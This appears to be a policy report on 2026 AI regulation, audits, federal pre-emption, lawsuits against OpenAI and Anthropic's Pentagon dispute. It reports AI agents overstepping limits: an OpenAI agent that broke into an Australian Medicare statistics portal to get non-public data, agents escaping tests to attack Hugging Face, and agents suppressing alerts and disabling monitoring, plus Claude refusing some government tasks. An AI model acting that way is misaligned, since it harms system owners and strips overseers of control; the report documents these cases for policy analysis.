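CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes earlier, more ambitious versions of the bill. Under an early one, if a model was certified when it injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. A later version would have created a state commission to write minimum standards based on existing law and advanced standards that went well beyond it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

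The enacted law makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit. Dropping the presumption removed the strongest reason for a company to volunteer for an audit, but also the serious danger that a lenient certifier could protect a careless developer from lawsuits by the people it harmed.

The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor can't seek a job with the company during the audit, or take on an audit if a business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules from the register and refer it to the attorney general. An earlier draft would also have made auditors wait a year before working for a company they had audited.

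Accenture's joint business with Anthropic could well disqualify it from conducting an audit of Anthropic required by state law. That wouldn't affect its present work, which no state law requires.

The California Chamber of Commerce strongly opposed a draft of AB 1405. Citizen Portal reports that the Chamber's witness, Laura Bennett, argued that a register was premature because auditors had no objective standards, and that inconsistent audits would "breed distrust". She was right about the lack of standards, and SB 813 partly addresses it by requiring the state to identify some a year before registration becomes compulsory.

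Both laws make more sense as preparation for a later mandate. Justine Gluck of the think tank Future of Privacy Forum told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and closely resembles SB 53. It covers similar companies and requires them to publish safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers.

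OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the New York law while asking Congress to act. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a major donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that tried to defeat Alex Bores, one of the law's two sponsors, when he ran for Congress. Meta set up its own fund in 2025 to back state candidates who favoured lighter AI regulation. Such spending is better evidence of what a company's leaders want than a statement welcoming a law that has already passed.

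Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of these state laws that requires an outside audit. From 2028, large developers with revenue above $500 million must have an independent audit every year. The auditors that California approves could be useful in Illinois, since few organisations can do the work.

### A national law in place of the states'

Congress can override state law by passing a national law on the same subject, which lawyers call federal pre-emption. Developers have wanted this for years. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield companies from state AI rules if they voluntarily cooperated with the federal government. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Amodei had opposed the freeze because it would have blocked state laws without replacing them, though he accepted that a federal transparency standard could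 one day override them.

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by California Republican Jay Obernolte. The 22 July text would divide developers into three groups based on their total revenue and spending on AI development over the previous three years.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Compulsory outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | None, but it must report on each new model and on serious incidents |
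| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | A yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework |
| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment of whether its safeguards are adequate |

Counting spending as well as revenue would catch a well-funded laboratory that has hardly begun to sell anything. California's threshold misses such a company.

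The third group's assessment would go further than any of the state laws by evaluating the safeguards themselves as well as the company's compliance with its own plan. Under the FRONTIER Act, a federally licensed verifier would decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, including the risk from internal use. The bill doesn't explain how to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of a deadly epidemic, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions.

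Each verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not soften the findings before officials saw them. The developer could redact the published version, but federal officials could read the full text, and participating state attorneys general could ask for a review of any redaction they thought too broad. METR has no comparable help when it disagrees with a redaction at Anthropic.

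The developer would still choose its verifier, but only from those with a licence. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems. But the bill would also protect them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so an injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct.

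Most violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $183 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the maximum penalty would be about 0.5% of its revenue. The emergency powers are a heavier threat. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Defying such an order would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully defied one could go to prison for ten years.

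No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from improvised measures like the export controls that took two Anthropic models off the market in June. It would also leave the decision to one cabinet member, who might be unwilling to act.

### What the states would give up

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on AI developers regarding disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. These are the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. California's register would probably survive, because it imposes duties on auditors rather than developers. States could also keep laws that protect children or apply to businesses generally. Their attorneys general could sue for the new federal penalties, but would have to wait if the federal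 government sued first.

The bill's timing favours developers. The ban on state rules would apply as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have at least a year to publish a federal framework and arrange the first audit. The licensed assessments could take longer still, because the government must first find verifiers to license. There might be about a year when no American law requires a frontier developer to have a safety plan. Congress could prevent this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal duties began.

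The bill would also let officials raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. That protects small firms as computing gets cheaper. But if researchers learned to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, only Congress could extend the law to it.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill was a variation on this one. According to thezvi, Calvin complained that some of its wording seemed intended to stop states from blocking dangerous AI systems. In September 2026, OpenAI moved from its voluntary proposal of 2025 to calling for mandatory national rules. This was a considerable change, but it came after the break-ins had made some regulation much more likely.

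The developers' best argument for a single set of rules is that they sell the same model in every state. From January 2027, a developer could have to report an incident to New York within three days and file a different report with California within 15. Every state could eventually demand its own audit, and the few people able to carry them out would repeat each other's work. States also lack the classified intelligence that helps federal testers judge weapons risks.

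Complying with several state laws is a modest burden for now, because the laws have much in common and a company can meet the shortest deadline everywhere. SB 813 requires California's agency to accept, where practicable, audits done elsewhere for similar purposes. States have acted while Congress hasn't, so a developer that asks them to stop is asking the public to give up developers' existing duties in exchange for future ones.

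The trade could still be worth making, because a federal power to stop a model and a compulsory judgment on its safeguards are both stronger than anything in SB 53. But those powers depend on a federal government willing to use them, and Trump has repeatedly promised not to slow AI down. A better deal would set a national minimum and let states go further, as American law often does on pollution and wages.

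### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI gave an AI agent a research task about medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from an Australian health statistics agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The model lacked the usual safeguards.

On 23 November, the minister responsible released to parliament almost 100 pages of government emails and messages that show how slowly the news spread. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence of events from them, using Australian dates.

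| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal (it was still 18 June in the United States) |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal |
| 11 September | Services Australia noticed the email |
| 15 September | Its staff confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline |
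| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach |
| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public |

OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to discover the breach and another four to report it. It emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, saying that the agent had read program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. The company had found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or passwords.

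The Australian government then took nine days to tell the prime minister's office. A briefing on 18 September called the breach "low impact" and found no regulatory implications. That day the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement, which would have given the government some control over when the public found out.

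A strict reporting law would have fixed only part of this. Under the 72-hour rule in the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI might have had to report the loss of control no later than 15 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did. But the report would have gone confidentially to the US Commerce Department, and the bill wouldn't have required OpenAI to tell Australia. A reporting deadline also can't start until the developer notices something, so the first eight weeks were a failure of monitoring.

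### What OpenAI answered in Sydney

Kwon flew to Sydney to testify in public before a parliamentary committee on AI on 6 October, and began with an apology. Altman had declined to appear, which spared him the questions and reduced attention to the hearing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). A separate Senate inquiry had asked Altman and Amodei in writing to attend a hearing in Canberra. Australian committees can summon people within the country but have no practical way to compel an executive who stays in California.

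When asked about the four-week delay, Kwon said that OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts first, and had since learned to tell victims even when it had only partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach if the company hadn't written. By then, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents.

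OpenAI promised to notify victims immediately in future, send them regular updates and review its tests going back to November 2025. It was spending more than $500,000 a day on the review. Kwon also said the company would welcome a law requiring developers to report such incidents.

He gave the committee an explanation and promises, but Australia still has no agreed right to inspect OpenAI's logs or test its fixes. The government was investigating the breach, considering whether it had broken Australian law, and planning AI safety legislation for 2027. An Anthropic witness told the same hearing that his company knew of no such incidents involving Australian government sites, which the committee also had to take largely on trust.

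### California's case against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His 31-page complaint makes two main claims, neither of which depends on SB 53.

The first claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning conduct that unreasonably interferes with the community's health, safety or comfort. Bonta argues that the company knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This made the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", he says, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). California has used nuisance law against manufacturers before, and in 2017 an appeals court upheld a ruling that three companies must pay to remove lead paint from older homes. That case dealt with paint already in homes,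 whereas much of Bonta's case concerns attacks that might happen later.

His other claim is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public. The company had described its tests as strictly controlled and constantly watched. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to the attorney general's office, OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping and misusing other people's systems. This may be the easier claim to prove, because the court can compare OpenAI's statements with its records, and the state doesn't have to show that anyone lost money.

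Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those profits would be difficult to calculate because OpenAI earned nothing directly from breaking into Hugging Face. The state would have to show how much OpenAI gained by testing models more cheaply or quickly than was safe.

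A court order could achieve more than a payment from OpenAI. It might require isolated test environments, prompt reports to victims or an outside monitor, and OpenAI couldn't withdraw from the order as it can from a voluntary commitment. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act first, OpenAI might argue that a state court's audit order imposed a new state duty in an area the bill reserves for federal law.

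OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misbehaving models since the break-in, citing its technical report, the independent investigation, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. These improvements came after the conduct in the complaint and don't address the claim that OpenAI had misled the public earlier.

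The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has cooperated. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month. According to The Vanguard USA, his complaint describes the response as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the case goes ahead, a judge can decide which documents the company must hand over, a power that neither METR nor the Australian committee has over its files in California.

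Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. The complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report that found more capable models harder to supervise. Companies may become more reluctant to publish such findings if prosecutors use them. A court could reduce that risk by giving OpenAI credit for prompt disclosure when deciding on a remedy, while still holding the company responsible for the original failure.

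Bonta sued even though California had a financial reason to be lenient with the AI industry. Investment in AI, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, has helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI was already facing lawsuits from at least eight other states over harm they say ChatGPT did to its users. The Canadian province of British Columbia has also sued the company over a school shooting, alleging that it failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

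### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer protection and competition law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. An official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September 2026. The investigation could end without action, or in a settlement that binds a company for many years.

Facebook's experience suggests how such a settlement could work. In 2012 the company settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about privacy, and agreed to an order requiring an outside firm to assess its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. The accounting firm PwC found the programme's controls effective for a period that included Facebook's discovery that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking the order. The assessments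 hadn't exposed the problem, but the order let the government seek a far larger penalty than it could have the first time.

### Jurisdiction before and after harm

A developer that supports a law before anything has gone wrong takes a risk, because it may later be the one that breaks it. Anthropic took this risk with SB 53, although it also helped shape the terms. Sending an executive to apologise after a break-in is easier and commits the company to less.

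OpenAI had also submitted to California's authority before the break-in. Bonta cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025 after it signed a binding agreement that included a committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. OpenAI needed his approval, so its signature is weak evidence of how willingly it accepted oversight. The agreement gave the state an established relationship with the company, though it didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start".

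Bonta didn't need OpenAI's consent to sue, so the suit doesn't show that the company accepts oversight. OpenAI could still show that by handing over the incident records without resisting, or by agreeing to a court order with an outside monitor before a judge imposes one. Its announcement of four outside assessors in the week of the suit is weaker evidence of willingness. ITPro describes OpenAI as under political pressure when it chose them, and Bonta's investigation had begun more than two months earlier.

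## Anthropic's limits on military use

In 2026, the American military objected more strongly to a developer's usage limits than any other customer did. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. The government declared the company a risk to national security, and two federal courts have since reached opposite conclusions about whether the government acted lawfully.

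### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a set of models built for national security work. The undisputed facts appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's policy for this work allowed much that its ordinary policy restricted, including offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always barred the two disputed uses.

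The Pentagon did not treat those bans as a security problem at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or shut down a model it had already delivered. It would learn that an analyst had broken the rules only if someone told it, and the public would probably never hear of classified work. Anthropic could also withdraw the limits at any time.

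In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon insisted that Anthropic remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In a later court petition, Anthropic dated the demand to September, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic gave up its other restrictions but kept the two bans.

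Anthropic had different reasons for limiting autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be grave. That objection could disappear as models improve. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, an objection that better models would not remove.

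On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. This made a compromise with Anthropic harder, because exempting the company would have meant making an exception to his own rule.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the second implied that it was essential to it.

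Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. That same week, the company dropped its pledge to pause, a voluntary limit that could have restricted its whole business, whereas the military limits ruled out only two uses by one customer.

### The orders of 27 February 2026

At 3:47 p.m., before the deadline, Donald Trump posted an order on social media directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

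Agencies that were not involved in the dispute complied within days. The Treasury and the State Department stopped using Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it.

The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth signed the designation the next day. Michael had been negotiating with Amodei for months. On 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat, he emailed Amodei about new contract wording and said, "I think we are very close here."

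### What the designation does to contractors

The Pentagon used two laws. One, which Congress first passed in 2010, lets the defence secretary keep a risky supplier out of the military's most sensitive computer systems, such as those used for intelligence work or weapons. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines a supply chain risk more broadly.

The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from military systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in their defence work. For example, a firm that builds radar for the air force and for civilian airports could not use Claude on the air force project but could still use it on the airport work. Hegseth's post would have stopped the firm from buying anything from Anthropic.

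Anthropic stressed this difference to reassure its customers. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, so the vast majority of customers were unaffected.

Even the narrower ban can be hard to obey, because a contractor may be using Claude without knowing it. For example, document-review software bought from another company might send files to Claude in the background. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to look for such indirect uses and to read carefully any certificate customers ask them to sign. A cautious firm might find it simpler to stop using Claude entirely than to prove which parts of its work don't use it.

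### Two early rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction suspending Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the 2010 law. SiliconANGLE's *Judge issues block on Pentagon’s label of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her finding that the Pentagon had "no legitimate basis" to infer from Anthropic's openly insisting on limits that it might commit sabotage. She did not order the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

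The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), the three judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. They sided with the government because they considered this financial harm to one company less serious than having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict". They had not yet ruled on whether the designation was legal.

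The conflict was the war with Iran. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic's Claude models supported American military operations there even after the talks had collapsed. This supports the court's view that the technology mattered to the war, and it counts against the claim that Anthropic could not be trusted to supply it.

### Judge Lin's judgment

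Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August. The government had first argued that Anthropic might disable or change Claude during an operation. It abandoned most of that argument after the evidence showed that a delivered model does not change on its own, that Anthropic cannot access it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before use. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly train its views into a future model before delivery. Lin thought this was equally true of any AI model whose inner workings people cannot read.

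She then considered whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids. Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected what it said, that the penalties would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for the penalties. If it succeeded, the government had to prove that it would have imposed them anyway.

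Much of Lin's evidence came from the officials' own statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and the penalties came a day after Amodei's public refusal.

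The timing is less decisive than Lin suggests. Hegseth had already threatened the designation on 24 February, tying it to Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms, so the penalties would have followed the deadline even if Amodei had published nothing on the 26th. The breadth of the penalties supports her argument better, because a department that merely wanted a more flexible supplier had no need to stop its contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work.

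Lin also found that the Pentagon had broken the 2010 law, which concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". She found that an American company that openly states its terms did not fit that description. The law also requires the secretary to decide that no milder measure would work, and the Pentagon had no record of considering any. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the penalties took effect, but she rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

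MeriTalk reports that the judgment also covered final decisions by eight other agencies to drop Anthropic. Five more agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, won on that claim because the evidence did not show that they had made a final decision.

In early September Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. His statement was consistent with Lin's ruling, which covered only the designation under the 2010 law. The designation under the 2018 law was still in force.

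### The appeals court's decision

The D.C. Circuit upheld that second designation two to one on 25 September. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, he found that the law applies to what a supplier does to a product, regardless of motive.

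The majority thought the Pentagon had good reason to worry. Claude had already refused some tasks for government users. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in an overseas military operation, which alarmed the Pentagon and the contractor that supplied the software. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's conclusion that a critical defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

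Lin had looked at similar evidence and found it weak. The refusals she examined were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The executive had put the question to a software supplier, and nobody tried to stop the operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the operation.

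| Question | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the law cover? | Under the 2010 law, an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system | Under the 2018 law, anyone who might manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it should have been heard before the penalties | Yes, it received prompt notice and could contest the decision afterwards |
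| What happened to the designation? | Struck down, with Hegseth's wider ban | Upheld |

The difference between the laws explains the first row but not the second, where two courts looked at the same officials' conduct and disagreed about their motive.

In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that a contractor would now have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She argued that Congress had been worried about threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries.

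Her objection matters beyond Anthropic because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that counts as manipulation, the Pentagon could designate any of them, provided it could also justify the finding of risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that the majority relied partly on refusals that Anthropic had since resolved and on updates that the company could send only "in theory".

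### What the rulings leave undecided

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) lists former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians among its supporters. The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad importance, which is hard to reconcile with a ruling that could affect every AI supplier.

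Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The petition was still pending in late November, so Anthropic entered December with one designation void and the other in force.

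Even a complete victory would not restore Anthropic's military business. Lin said the Pentagon may choose another supplier, as long as it does so lawfully. Both cases concern what the government may do, beyond switching suppliers, to a company that refuses its terms. Neither gives a developer the right to sell to the military on the developer's own terms.

The courts have also not agreed on what happens to a company that refuses privately. Lin's free speech ruling protects a developer that criticises the government in public, but it would do little for one that only declined the same clause in a private email. That company would have to rely on the limits in the procurement laws, which are loose under the D.C. Circuit's reading.

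### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and says its contracts also contain limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a July statement of principles that rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and "high-stakes automated decisions".

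On paper, OpenAI's limits are at least as strict as those Anthropic wanted. But Hegseth had ordered that every AI contract allow any lawful use. Either he made an exception for OpenAI that he had refused to Anthropic, or OpenAI's limits forbid only what the law or Pentagon policy already forbids.

The second explanation is more likely. Contract extracts that OpenAI released when it announced the deal barred its technology from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, this limit would loosen too. The July statement has no such qualification, and OpenAI may have renegotiated in between.

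In a memo to employees that leaked in early March, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had agreed with the Pentagon "safety theater". Anthropic had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge.

The companies also differ over who decides whether a use is acceptable. According to a declaration by Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company to get an exception to one of its limits. OpenAI says the role of companies like itself is to help inform such decisions, "not make them alone". That leaves the final decision with the government, though the statement doesn't say what OpenAI could do if it thought the Pentagon had broken the contract.

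Less evidence is available about Google and xAI, which received Pentagon agreements of the same maximum value as Anthropic's in July 2025. Hegseth's order applied to their contracts too, and he told Amodei that no other Pentagon supplier had ever raised Anthropic's concerns. Both facts suggest that any limits in their terms add little to existing law. If so, Anthropic was the only one of the four companies to insist on limits that the Pentagon couldn't change on its own.

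### Who should decide

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can ban a weapon or refuse to pay for it, but nobody elected Amodei. If Anthropic may forbid a lawful military use because it disapproves, so may every other supplier, and a country's defence policy would depend partly on the opinions of whichever companies make the best software. Michael welcomed the September ruling, saying that no private company would now "insert their opinions in the chain of command".

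Armed forces also need equipment that works when they use it. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses. An officer under missile attack can't wait for the supplier to approve an exception. The officer also can't easily tell in advance whether a model trained to avoid certain tasks will wrongly refuse a permitted request.

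The case for Anthropic begins with its knowledge of its own model, which it had tested and judged too unreliable to choose whom to kill. A company that makes helicopter engines would likewise be right to refuse to certify them for an altitude at which they sometimes fail, even if flying there is legal. The Pentagon is free to disagree and buy another model, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

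The word "lawful" also offers less protection than it appears to. American limits on autonomous weapons come largely from Pentagon policy, which a defence secretary can rewrite. An agency may be able to buy location records that it would need a warrant to demand from a phone company. Congress wrote the surveillance rules when it was impractical for analysts to read such records for the whole population, but an AI system might turn them into a profile of every citizen.

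The Pentagon says it wants neither of the disputed uses. Spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the American radio station WFMD. If so, the limits would have had little practical effect on the military. But the real dispute was over who would decide difficult cases, since both sides could accept the same wording and still disagree about a particular system, such as a missile defence battery that fires automatically because no human could react in time.

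The scope of the limits remains in dispute. According to Freedom Bunker, Michael said on CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude for battlefield management and weapons development. Anthropic's standard terms may well do so, but the court record shows that in the negotiations the company had dropped every restriction except the two bans.

The government has the better argument about who should command the military, and that argument defeats any company's claim to a right to keep its contract. But it doesn't justify the government's other actions. A department that can't rely on Claude has a good reason to remove it from its weapons, but not to stop a contractor from using it to design an airport. Legislation would also address Anthropic's concern about outdated surveillance law better than a contract would, because it would bind every supplier and the Pentagon itself. OpenAI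 says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

### What the refusal cost

Refusing was a costly signal in the sense described earlier, because Anthropic knew by 24 February what the Pentagon was threatening. It is harder to establish how much Anthropic has lost by refusing.

The direct loss is small. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. All its government contracts together bring in less than 1 per cent of annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

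Anthropic could lose much more revenue from contractors and worried commercial customers. In court, it estimated that the full set of restrictions would reduce its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers had contacted it with doubts about working with the company. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which is unrelated to defence.

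Anthropic had a reason to make these losses sound large, because it was trying to persuade a judge that it needed urgent protection. The losses were also forecasts that assumed nobody would intervene, and Lin's injunction came less than a month after the designation. Semafor reported that the injunction eased fears that Anthropic would become an industry outcast and lose customers beyond defence. The company's share prospectus says only that it "may experience material revenue losses" because of the dispute.

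The Pentagon seems to have managed without Claude. Michael said in June that it had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers and was installing models from OpenAI and Google on classified networks with minimal disruption, though he had every reason to play down the difficulty. Officials intended to finish the move by the end of September. In November, Michael said the military was not using Claude for "war activities".

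Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic, evidently because they wanted its technology badly enough to use a supplier the government had called untrustworthy. According to news reports in April, the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model.

If rivals now do the work Anthropic refused, the limits have kept Claude out of that work but may not have prevented it. That may be enough for a company that doesn't want to take part, but it is a poor result if the aim was to protect Americans from surveillance, unless the publicity leads Congress to act.

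### Why rising revenue doesn't show that the stand paid

Some customers approved of the refusal. The journalist Barbara Booth reported that on 28 February, the day after the government's orders, Claude passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Anthropic's annual revenue run rate (a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from about $14 billion in February to more than $30 billion in April.

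Much of the revenue growth came too early to be a result of the dispute. Booth put the run rate at nearly $20 billion in early March. Revenue figures take time to collect, so most of that increase must reflect sales made before the dispute peaked.

App downloads also can't account for the revenue, because at $20 a month Anthropic would need around 42 million new paying subscribers to add $10 billion a year in revenue. Booth names a more plausible source, Claude Code, a programming tool that was already bringing in billions of dollars a year from developers and large companies. Those customers had practical reasons to buy it whatever they thought about autonomous weapons.

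The April figure is also a poor measure of how much the government's punishment hurt Anthropic. Lin had suspended the wider ban by then, so the figure reflects a period when Anthropic had court protection. Fast growth can also hide lost revenue. If Anthropic would otherwise have reached $33 billion, for example, the dispute cost it $3 billion a year even though its revenue doubled.

A better test would compare customers that do a lot of defence work with similar ones that do none. If the first group cut its spending on Claude after February while the second did not, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of the damage. Anthropic has the data to do this but hasn't published anything that detailed.

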